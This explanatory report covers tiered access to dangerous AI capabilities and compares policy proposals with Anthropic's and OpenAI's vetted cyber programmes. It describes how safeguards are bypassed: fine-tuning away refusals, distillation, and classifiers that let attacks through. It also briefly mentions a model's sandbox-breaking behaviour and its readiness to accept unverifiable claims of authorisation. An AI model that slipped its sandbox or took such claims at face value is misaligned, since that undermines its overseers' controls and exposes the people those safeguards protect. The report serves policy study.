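# Restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities in hacking, biological design and AI research, and how long a restricted tier can stay ahead

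## What does it mean to restrict one capability and release the rest?

A developer that restricts access by capability lets anyone use an AI model for most purposes but keeps its most dangerous abilities for users it has checked. These abilities are breaking into computers, designing harmful biology and speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, have both offered models this way since April 2026. For example, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable is open to everyone and Mythos only to organisations that apply.

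In this report, a public model is one that anyone may use, with safeguards that block or weaken it in dangerous areas. A restricted tier is a model, or a setting of a model, whose dangerous abilities only vetted users may use. A vetted user is a person or organisation whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

### How one model comes to have many abilities

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by more than 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose AI" to mean models that can do many kinds of task. Such a model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of differing strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. During training, the network processes an example, and an algorithm measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The network gains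 any ability in programming or biology through these adjustments, not from rules that someone wrote, so the ability is stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, through the network over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The examples include computer code, reports of software faults and biology papers side by side. In post-training, the developer turns the resulting model into a usable product. Much of this stage is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data. Developers also train the model to decline certain requests at this stage.

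The abilities overlap because they rely on the same skills. Repairing a program and attacking it both require understanding what it does and noticing where it goes wrong. Anthropic found in testing that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that began the current wave of restricted releases, was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model for this and that the ability followed from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. It added that the same gains made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

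Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, questioned that account and suspected that most of the jump came from explicit and serious reinforcement training, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts. The disagreement matters because a developer could skip special training in hacking, but if the ability comes with general programming skill, the developer couldn't avoid it without making the model worse at programming. Anthropic's account deserves more weight because the company knows how it trained the model and Beren was guessing from outside, though we have only the company's word for it.

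In biology, general models are distinct from biological design tools. A general model has learned a great deal of published biology and can explain, plan and advise in ordinary language. A biological design tool is trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design them. Evo 2, for example, works on genomes. Bengio and colleagues count these tools as general-purpose too, because a model that predicts protein structure is also useful for predicting how proteins interact or for designing new ones.

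### What a developer can and cannot control

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving help it is able to give. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as refusals it learned in post-training. Others are separate from the model, and the most important of these is the classifier, an automated check that labels requests or answers as allowed or not. Safeguards don't remove the underlying ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model, which exists during training and has no safeguards.

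These restrictions work only while the developer keeps the weights. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can run the classifier on every request and answer, and can cut a customer off. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, then run it without the classifier or fine-tune the refusals away, and the developer can't withdraw access afterwards.

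Keeping a model's weights private does not fully prevent others from copying its abilities, because they can train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used the output of its large model R1 to fine-tune smaller ones. In one case the fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting the cost of pre-training the smaller model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

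### One request under three kinds of restriction

"Restricting a capability" can mean leaving the ability out of the model, blocking it for most users, or withholding the whole model.

In December 2025 the maintainers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, announced a critical flaw in one of its components that lets an outsider run commands on servers without the fix. Suppose a user asks an AI model for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. A criminal would use it to break into other people's servers, while a company's security staff would run it on their own test server to check that their fix works. Abilities like this are dual use, meaning that they can serve both protective and harmful ends, and the wording of the request may not reveal which the user intends.

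One way to restrict a capability is to leave it out of the model. The model would then try and fail, or produce a program that does not work. Security staff would get the same result as criminals, because the developer would have nothing to unlock for them. The advantage is that a thief who stole the weights would get a model that can't do the job, at least until somebody trained it further. One obvious way to leave an ability out is to filter the training data, and Bengio and colleagues note that data curation can remove examples containing dangerous knowledge. Filtering would probably not be enough to stop the React request, because the user can paste in a public description of the flaw and the rest is programming. It looks more promising where the danger lies in rare facts than in a general skill.

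Today's restricted tiers mostly rely on blocking. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how the company's models answer this request for an exploit. An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 gets either a notice that the chat raised a possible cybersecurity risk or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions of the software. A vetted user of the same model gets the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and written instructions.

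OpenAI then asked for the exploit to be run against a live address, and the model refused the vetted user too. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI was previewing with a smaller group under stronger checks, carried out the request, and the company says it verified the result on a test service. OpenAI trained this variant mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The levels of access therefore differ in which requests the model refuses, and only slightly, if at all, in the model's capability.

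Instead of simply refusing a blocked request, some public models use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model to answer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers block exploit generation and that Opus 4.8, an older model, answers instead. The user loses the newest model's skill for that request only. A public model with this fallback should perform like its predecessor on hacking tasks, and Anthropic found that an earlier version, Fable 5, did.

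The remaining option is to withhold the new model, so that ordinary users cannot send it the React request or any other. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, describing the model as open to certain customers in a limited preview but not for general access. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building exploits as a primary reason for that decision. Withholding needs no classifier that can tell a good request from a bad one. Its drawback is that people who wanted help with accounting software or a chemistry course also go without the model, and commercial developers do not seem willing to accept that for long. Anthropic moved from a handful of permitted organisations to a public version in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

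These arrangements differ in what a thief would gain by stealing the weights. Stealing a blocked or withheld model would give the thief its full dangerous capability, because the classifiers and customer checks would remain with the developer.

### Why hacking, biology and AI research

Developers could in principle restrict any capability, but their focus on these three goes back to the safety policies they began publishing in 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common threats were help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and automated AI research. Mass persuasion and models that copy themselves across servers appear in only some of the policies.

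Hacking and biology are on the list because a few people could use them to harm very many. A flaw in common software is present on every machine that runs it, so an attack that works once can work many thousands of times. An infectious agent spreads without further effort from whoever released it. Models already have some hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has tested models for hacking skill since 2023, reports that the best ones could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before Mythos Preview. When the institute gave Mythos Preview access to a vulnerable network and directed it to attack, the model carried out a multi-stage attack. These were controlled tests on weak targets, so they don't show how it would do against a well-defended company.

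AI research poses a less direct risk than hacking or biological design. Writing better training code hurts nobody, but a model that does AI research at the level of a human expert could speed up every other ability, including those two, and could do so for developers who apply no safeguards. Companies agree less about covering this risk. By a count of the threats METR lists for each company, eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons and only six cover AI research.

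Observers disagree about how far developers have already automated AI research. Anthropic's September 2026 system card rates the risk from automated AI research as low, arguing that the model remains well below the company's own researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a later METR estimate that AI now speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The post argues that the company can no longer say with confidence that it is below its own limit. The estimate concerns an unreleased internal model, so it does not strictly contradict Anthropic's assessment of the released one, but it does make the low rating harder to accept.

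Developers call these limits capability thresholds. Each is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add protections, and nine of METR's twelve policies contain them. OpenAI has two. A model that reaches "High" must have strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development. In biology, "High" means giving a novice with basic relevant training meaningfully more help towards a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Anthropic has similar thresholds, called CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for replacing the rare experts needed to make novel ones. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2. The uncertainty is not surprising, because no single test result shows that a model has crossed a threshold. While agreeing with the verdict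 on CB-2 for the later Mythos 5.2, thezvi complains that Anthropic does not say what score would have changed it.

### Five premises

A restricted tier can only do what its supporters want if several things are true together.

The ability has to be separable, meaning that a developer can withhold it without damaging the useful abilities around it. Current safeguards separate abilities only roughly. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security, though most biology research has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which introduced the first Fable model in June, that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

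The developer must also be able to vet users. Names and employers are easier to check than intentions. An honest customer's account can also be stolen, which is why OpenAI requires stronger login protection from people who use its most permissive models. The vetting has to happen outside the conversation, because a model may accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. According to Anthropic's own assessment, Mythos 5.1 does this somewhat more readily than another recent Claude model.

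Besides vetting applicants, the developer has to contain the capability, which means keeping it from people who never applied. The public model's safeguards have to hold against them, the weights have to stay with the developer, and competitors must not be able to copy the capability by distillation. Anthropic called its hacking safeguards on Fable 5 "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a single successful break can do.

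Even perfect containment only delays wider access, so a restricted tier is useful only while its developer stays ahead. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from a policy think tank, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones and expects that Mythos's abilities will not stay exclusive. American rivals can catch up faster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 is on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, and a restricted tier keeps its purpose until someone offers the same ability to everyone without safeguards.

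Finally, defenders have to use the time that restriction gives them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and software foundations so that they could find and patch flaws in their own code before that model or a similar one became widely available. AI has sped up finding flaws, but IAPS warns that repairs may not keep up. An attacker who gets a comparable model could still exploit any flaw that defenders have found but not yet repaired.

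## Who proposes restricting access by capability, and on what grounds?

Holding back part of an AI release became prominent in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. Because larger versions tend to write more convincingly, OpenAI released the model's four sizes one at a time, from the smallest (124 million weights) in February to the largest (1.5 billion) nine months later. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of the release.

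OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 to give researchers time to study misuse and the public time to grow more sceptical of what it reads. Policy researchers now call such a period an adaptation buffer. During the delay, four universities and institutes studied the model, and OpenAI watched forums where disinformation groups gather. It found some talk of misuse but no working tools, though it admitted it could not see what governments were doing. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, and OpenAI concluded that secrecy would no longer stop anyone determined. GPT-2 is weak evidence for either side of the later debate, because it could have done little harm even without a delay.

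A staged release can also end early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion online before publishing the weights, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Structured access

When OpenAI limited its hacking model GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users in April 2026, Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* brought up the earlier restriction of GPT-2. But OpenAI restricted GPT-2 by at first releasing only smaller versions, which were worse at everything, including harmless writing. For this reason, Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) criticised model size as a very imprecise control and proposed an alternative.

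Shevlane argued that a developer can let people use a model as a tool without giving them the information in its weights. This approach, called structured access, requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own.

The main argument for this arrangement is that publishing only part of the information about a technology cannot separate good uses from bad, because anyone who knows enough to use it at all can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so people couldn't use it unless they found a substitute online, which gave them unrestricted use. OpenAI instead kept GPT-3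 on its own computers, sorted uses into allowed, forbidden and case-by-case, and could block customers who broke the rules. Shevlane suggested that developers could also offer different levels of access to different kinds of user, which is roughly what they now do.

An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives developers control over everyone else's access. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release would not share out that control either, because each user could use the model freely but would have no say in how others use it. This is a good answer to people who equate open release with democracy, but it does not make structured access democratic, and the objection holds as long as companies write their own rules.

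### Giving defenders a head start

Shevlane mainly wanted to keep harmful users out. In June 2025 the think tank IAPS added the aim of getting dangerous hacking capabilities to defenders first. Its report *Asymmetry by Design* called this strategy "differential access". A later IAPS memo, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, describes it as promoting adoption among defenders while limiting access to capabilities that could threaten national security.

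IAPS assumes that no restriction holds completely. Attackers may steal a model, use an open-weight one slightly behind the best, or, if they work for a state, build their own. Defenders will then be unprepared if the developer has denied them access too. IAPS calls this an "offensive overhang". It complains that developers usually ask how people could misuse a capability and seldom ask which defenders could safely use it. It distinguishes three approaches.

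| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Modest ones, or ones that open-weight models already match | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | Medium to high risk | Vetted users, in tiers | Slow and complicated to run |
| Deny by default | Ones that could give a small group the hacking power of a state | A few defenders, closely monitored | Most defenders go without |

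To choose among them, a developer first measures the model's hacking skill on a seven-level scale based on one from the UK AI Security Institute. Level 0 means no skill, and level 6 means the skill of a well-resourced state. A model that reaches level 2 in one area and level 5 in another should be treated as level 5. IAPS uses skill as a stand-in for risk because the damage from a release depends on many things that are hard to predict.

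The developer then sets a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source software, and looks for defenders who can achieve it. IAPS rates defenders by maturity (how securely and competently they could use the model) and criticality (how much depends on them). Large cloud companies and operating system makers rate high on both. Power companies are critical but often lack AI expertise, so IAPS suggests working through the security firms that protect them. Independent researchers have the skill but are numerous and hard to supervise, and would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous. The developer chooses its approach by weighing the model's skill, the defenders' ratings and the goal together.

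Some defenders could benefit without using the model themselves. In one of IAPS's examples, a government keeps a very capable model to itself and uses it to run test attacks on other organisations to show them their weaknesses.

Access does not protect an organisation that cannot make use of it. IAPS examined five attacks on critical infrastructure and attributed all of them mainly or wholly to poor configuration. The 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, for instance, used a remote login that required only a password. Software flaws played a part in only two of the five. A model that finds such flaws would have done little to stop the other three, so IAPS also wants AI tools that spot bad configuration.

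In Lawfare in 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had started their own programmes, the same writers objected that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* adds that developers choose their partners without seeing the whole threat, whereas the American government has classified intelligence. These criticisms of how companies have carried out the idea also suggest that a developer can't carry it out alone.

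### Matching credentials to answers

IAPS's tiers sort users mainly by the kind of organisation they belong to. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a more detailed scheme that would also sort the model's answers. The paper begins with a question a vaccine researcher might ask: which features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? As with the React exploit, the wording doesn't reveal the user's purpose, and users can lie about it. Wybitul proposes that developers check evidence that is harder to fake, such as identity documents, institutional affiliations and official certificates.

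Each category of risky content would require its own credential. In the pathogen biology example, anyone can access basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier labels the model's answer, and if the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and explains which one is needed. When the classifier is unsure, the system can log the exchange and hold the answer for review. An identity check through a commercial service costs less than $2 per user.

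This looks like a clear gain for requests that models already refuse, because researchers could get answers by proving who they are. But Wybitul would also put some requests that models now answer behind a check, because a malicious user can sometimes piece together a dangerous answer from innocent-looking questions. Honest users would then have to pass a check to ask those questions.

To estimate the burden, Wybitul searched the topics of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for keywords related to pathogens and found them in 0.85%. The estimate assumes that every such conversation would need a credential, so a more selective system should affect fewer. But this average is a poor guide to the burden on the people affected, because most users never ask about pathogens, while a microbiologist might face the check every day.

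Another weakness of the scheme is that a biosafety certificate shows someone has learned to handle dangerous organisms but doesn't guarantee that they mean well. Wybitul also acknowledges that researchers in countries without equivalent certificates could lose access, and that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance. The paper proposes a design but does not test it. It discusses ordinary classifiers as the proven way to sort answers. Its more ambitious alternative, gradient routing, would confine each topic to its own part of the model, but is still theoretical.

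### A monopoly on the most dangerous training

Structured access, differential access and credentials all apply after somebody has trained a dangerous model. The philosopher William MacAskill would intervene earlier. His January 2026 note for the research organisation Forethought, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, proposes that only an international project may train certain kinds of AI. He describes the note as closer to work in progress.

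The monopoly would cover only training runs that use more computation than a set threshold and aim to build AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train any other model, including very large ones for other purposes.

MacAskill singles out AI research because he thinks it drives the other dangers. Once AI can do all the work of improving AI, he expects progress to become extremely fast. Developers would then move quickly from easily controlled systems to ones that might be very hard to control, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a companion note, says even a short monopoly would be valuable because the project could use it to pause for a few months. It favours a coalition of democracies,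 so that no single country ends up in control. Without the expected acceleration, most of the case for a monopoly would disappear, though the concern about pathogens would remain.

The other half of the proposal is to speed up helpful AI through grants, prizes and advance promises to buy it. MacAskill's examples are AI that forecasts events, analyses policy or finds agreements between rivals, to help governments keep up with rapid change. A ban on all advanced AI outside the project, which most earlier plans implied, would stop this work. He also expects companies to accept a narrow monopoly more readily than a broad one, and other countries to have less reason to race if they share in the benefits.

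For enforcement, he suggests either permits for large training runs or a simple ban on models that meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. Only a few companies can afford large training runs, so inspectors could test models at intervals during training or work inside the companies.

A reader of the note asked how anyone would draw the line around AI that can do AI research. MacAskill argues that fraud is illegal even though no law can list every form of it. For a rule about aims, that comparison doesn't reassure me, because fraud normally involves intent and a dangerous ability may not.

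Anthropic says Mythos Preview became good at hacking without being trained specifically for it. Similarly, because much of AI research is programming, a company could produce a capable AI researcher while trying only to build a better programmer. A rule against trying to build AI researchers would not cover that model, while a rule against any model that can do AI research might also ban good programming models. MacAskill himself names two other risks: the rules might overlook a dangerous capability, and outsiders might add one to a permitted model by fine-tuning. He thinks a little more danger could be worth accepting to keep the helpful capabilities.

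### The case against restriction

Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai also fears concentrated power but draws the opposite conclusion. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal to regulate and possibly license the most capable models, though much of the argument also applies to restricted tiers.

Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can make one that can't be misused. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep people away from the full model and offer them a narrow service instead. Those who have the full model gain a large advantage, which grows because they can use it to build the next one. Everyone else who wants power or money then has a strong reason to get the full model too. Some will steal it. Others will train their own, which he estimates would cost about $100 million, an amount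 most governments and any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. The rich and the unscrupulous end up with full models, while the public has only the narrow service. He expects a gap that wide to lead to subjection or violence.

Howard also thinks restriction weakens defence, because most people are not criminals and wide access would put far more expertise to work against threats than a few companies could hire. He would punish harmful uses and protect the places where harm can occur, for example by securing benchtop DNA printers if they could make a dangerous pathogen. Shevlane cites the screening of DNA orders as a precedent for structured access, so the two could agree on securing the printers and still disagree on restricting access to AI.

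Today's restricted tiers address part of this complaint. According to Tech Brew, OpenAI said in April 2026 that it would extend its vetted-access programme to thousands of individual defenders, far more than a handful of employees. But those defenders still use a service on OpenAI's terms, and the company keeps the full model.

The case is weaker where it relies on punishment and time. A penalty comes too late to stop an epidemic, and may not deter someone willing to start one. Howard also argued that society had time to learn before regulating, citing an estimate of less than a 1% chance of transformative general AI by 2043. The rapid growth in models' hacking ability since then suggests society has less time than he expected. His argument is more persuasive for hacking than for biology, because a defender who finds a software flaw can repair it.

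### Opening models by degrees

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants to keep many of the benefits of open-weight models without releasing every model. Its *Beyond the binary* proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds, and most models could remain free to download.

If a model above the threshold has clear scientific value, its developer could allow only credentialed researchers to download it, as UK Biobank does with medical data. The developer could also offer a sandbox, a closed environment in which researchers run the model without holding the weights. The Centre for Future Generations accepts that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers. It also wants governments to prepare for misuse by setting up systems for reporting incidents and controlling laboratory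 equipment more tightly.

The Centre for Future Generations bases its case for common standards on how differently companies now act. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that the think tank says scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The think tank concedes that those benchmarks are not equivalent to Anthropic's tests for weapons risk, so the example is better evidence that companies act inconsistently than that the two models are equally dangerous.

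Restricted downloads are the weakest part of the plan. A researcher who has the weights can copy them, and a single leak would make the model public permanently. A sandbox avoids this, but it is structured access and no longer an open-weight release. The standards would also have little effect on a developer that ignored them.

### Disagreements of fact and of value

Evidence could settle some of these disputes, such as how long a restriction delays others. Howard calls trying to control models pointless because people can copy them so easily. IAPS agrees that attackers will eventually get similar capabilities, but expects defenders to gain from having them first. Tech Brew reports that open-weight models tend to catch up within months. Whether that gives defenders enough time depends on how fast they can work.

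They also disagree about who would benefit most from open access. Howard expects the many well-meaning users to outweigh the few criminals. IAPS points out that many hospitals, schools and water utilities lack the staff and money to use even basic security tools, so attackers might start using a new model before these defenders do. Both could be right about different targets, since a large software company has far more staff and money for security than a small water utility.

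Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Suppose releasing a model openly would help millions of researchers but carry a small chance of a deadly epidemic. The Centre for Future Generations would ask the developer to show that the risk was under control before release. Howard puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict access, and asks regulators first to do no harm. Wybitul accepts that some honest users must identify themselves to get an answer, whereas Howard considers the surveillance needed to control AI dangerous in itself.

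The dispute over power is partly empirical and partly about principle. Shevlane and MacAskill think public institutions could responsibly hold the power to restrict AI. Howard expects companies to capture any licensing board, a prediction that experience could test. He also objects to an unelected board deciding who may build the most powerful technology, and that objection would apply even to a well-run board.

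## How do the restricted tiers for hacking work?

Restricted tiers are most developed in hacking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now run programmes that give vetted defenders more help with attacking software than ordinary users can get. Anthropic started by withholding a whole model from ordinary users and now offers both groups the same models with different safeguards. OpenAI started mainly with different safeguards and now also trains separate, more capable hacking models.

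### From one withheld model to two versions

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first users in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the total to about 50 members. The price was $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it wrote, though Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits towards members' use.

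In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and the company estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included power, water and healthcare organisations, and many were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. Choosing suppliers makes sense when places are limited, because one repair by a supplier protects every customer who installs the update.

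This still left out most defenders. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. But it said on 2 June that a general release would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. These safeguards would have to stop attackers without blocking defenders' work.

Only a week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted users. It seems to have managed this by accepting safeguards that were strong but not very precise. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Fable 5 as blocking dual-use hacking work, whoever asks for it. An American export order soon interrupted access to both models, but Anthropic kept the split and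 repeated it with versions 5.1 and 5.2. The blocks have since become narrower. Help Net Security reports that in early testing of Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer hacking blocks than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

In August Anthropic also began to offer the results of Mythos's work without direct access to the model. Its product Claude Security scans a customer's code with Mythos and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. The customer can't instruct Mythos to do anything else, such as write an exploit. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because it lets a malicious user try to steer the model towards harm.

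Any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, so it reaches organisations that have not been vetted for hacking work. It still carries some risk, because anyone can obtain the code of open-source software, and a description of an unrepaired flaw is useful to an attacker. Anthropic says the product is for scanning code that the customer owns, so the risk depends partly on how well the company can enforce that.

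### The Cyber Verification Program

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a second scheme for its less capable models. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as a free programme that let security professionals use the Opus and Sonnet models with fewer interruptions. It had a single level of access. In October Anthropic merged the two into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members moved to the highest level and did not need new approval for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

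All three levels include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The levels differ in how much the safeguards block. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid personal account can therefore apply to use Mythos, which only about 50 organisations could use in April. The safeguards will still block most of the researcher's offensive work.

The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker.

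| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Also penetration tests, simulated attacks and writing exploits | Also tests of critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
| Main evidence | Identity check and a description of the work | Proof of experience in offensive testing | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
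| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The security controls are meant to stop an outsider from taking over an approved account. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and a fake login page can't capture the phishing-resistant kind. An access key lets a program use the model without a person logging in, so a thief who copies one gets the same access until it expires. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant login and no longer allows long-lived keys. Applicants attest that they have these controls. Anthropic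 relies on their word for some, such as background checks, while its developer console enforces others and keeps a workspace inactive until it meets the requirements.

At the two higher levels, an organisation may add only people from the team it named in its application, and each administrator counts towards the user limit. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the extra access until the number of users comes back down. A large company can hold several levels at once, and Anthropic advises it to give Specialized Access only to the few people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access.

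Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for patterns of misuse across several requests. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Retention is awkward for organisations with secret code, and some have an exemption. In November, Anthropic was still testing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in a private beta with a few customers. The system runs automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

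Every level forbids requests with a stated malicious purpose, as well as mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. At the Red Team level, the safeguards still block in real time the deployment of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) and tests of high-risk safety systems. The programme loosens only the hacking safeguards, so a vetted penetration tester who asks about dangerous biology meets the same blocks as before.

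Access has continued to widen since October. Mythos 5.2, which joined the programme in November, costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that American public-sector security teams can now also use it on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work, if they pass the Cyber Verification Program's checks and meet further requirements.

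### Anthropic's test of the levels

To see whether the levels worked as intended, Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage hacking operation. The model made five attempts at each challenge under each set of safeguards. The safeguards for users outside the programme blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The Red Team Access safeguards blocked none, and 34 succeeded.

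Those 34 successes come to 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.6% of attempts with no safeguards, which Anthropic treats as the result for Specialized Access. Red Team members therefore seem to lose almost nothing on this kind of task. The extra freedom of Specialized Access must matter for other work, such as tests of power grids.

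The Defense Access result is harder to judge. Every attempt that wasn't blocked succeeded, so the model's full ability appears to be available whenever the classifier fails to block an attempt. Four successes in 50 is a low rate, but an attacker can try many times, and Defense Access is the easiest level to enter. The test is also small, and all four successes could have come from one challenge that the classifier misjudged. If so, another set of ten challenges might give quite a different rate.

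Anthropic built the safeguards, ran the test and published the results, so outside confirmation would make them more convincing. The test also used set challenges, and a person trying to trick the safeguards would probably succeed more often. The 46 blocks don't show how often Defense Access interrupts work it is supposed to allow. Still, the differences between 0, 4 and 34 successes are large enough to show that a developer can greatly change what the same model can do in practice by changing its safeguards.

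Scores on the same benchmark show how much Anthropic now relies on those safeguards. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, the newest Mythos in October, scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, which anyone could use with safeguards on, scored 67.6% with them off. Mythos 5.2 regained the lead in November with 76.3%, but Fable 5.2 has the same underlying ability.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

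OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, relied from the start on identity checks and looser safeguards. In the React example, it let vetted users of GPT-5.5 build an exploit, but only users of the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber could attack live addresses. OpenAI said in May that its safeguards still blocked vetted users of GPT-5.5 from using the model to steal login details or deploy malware.

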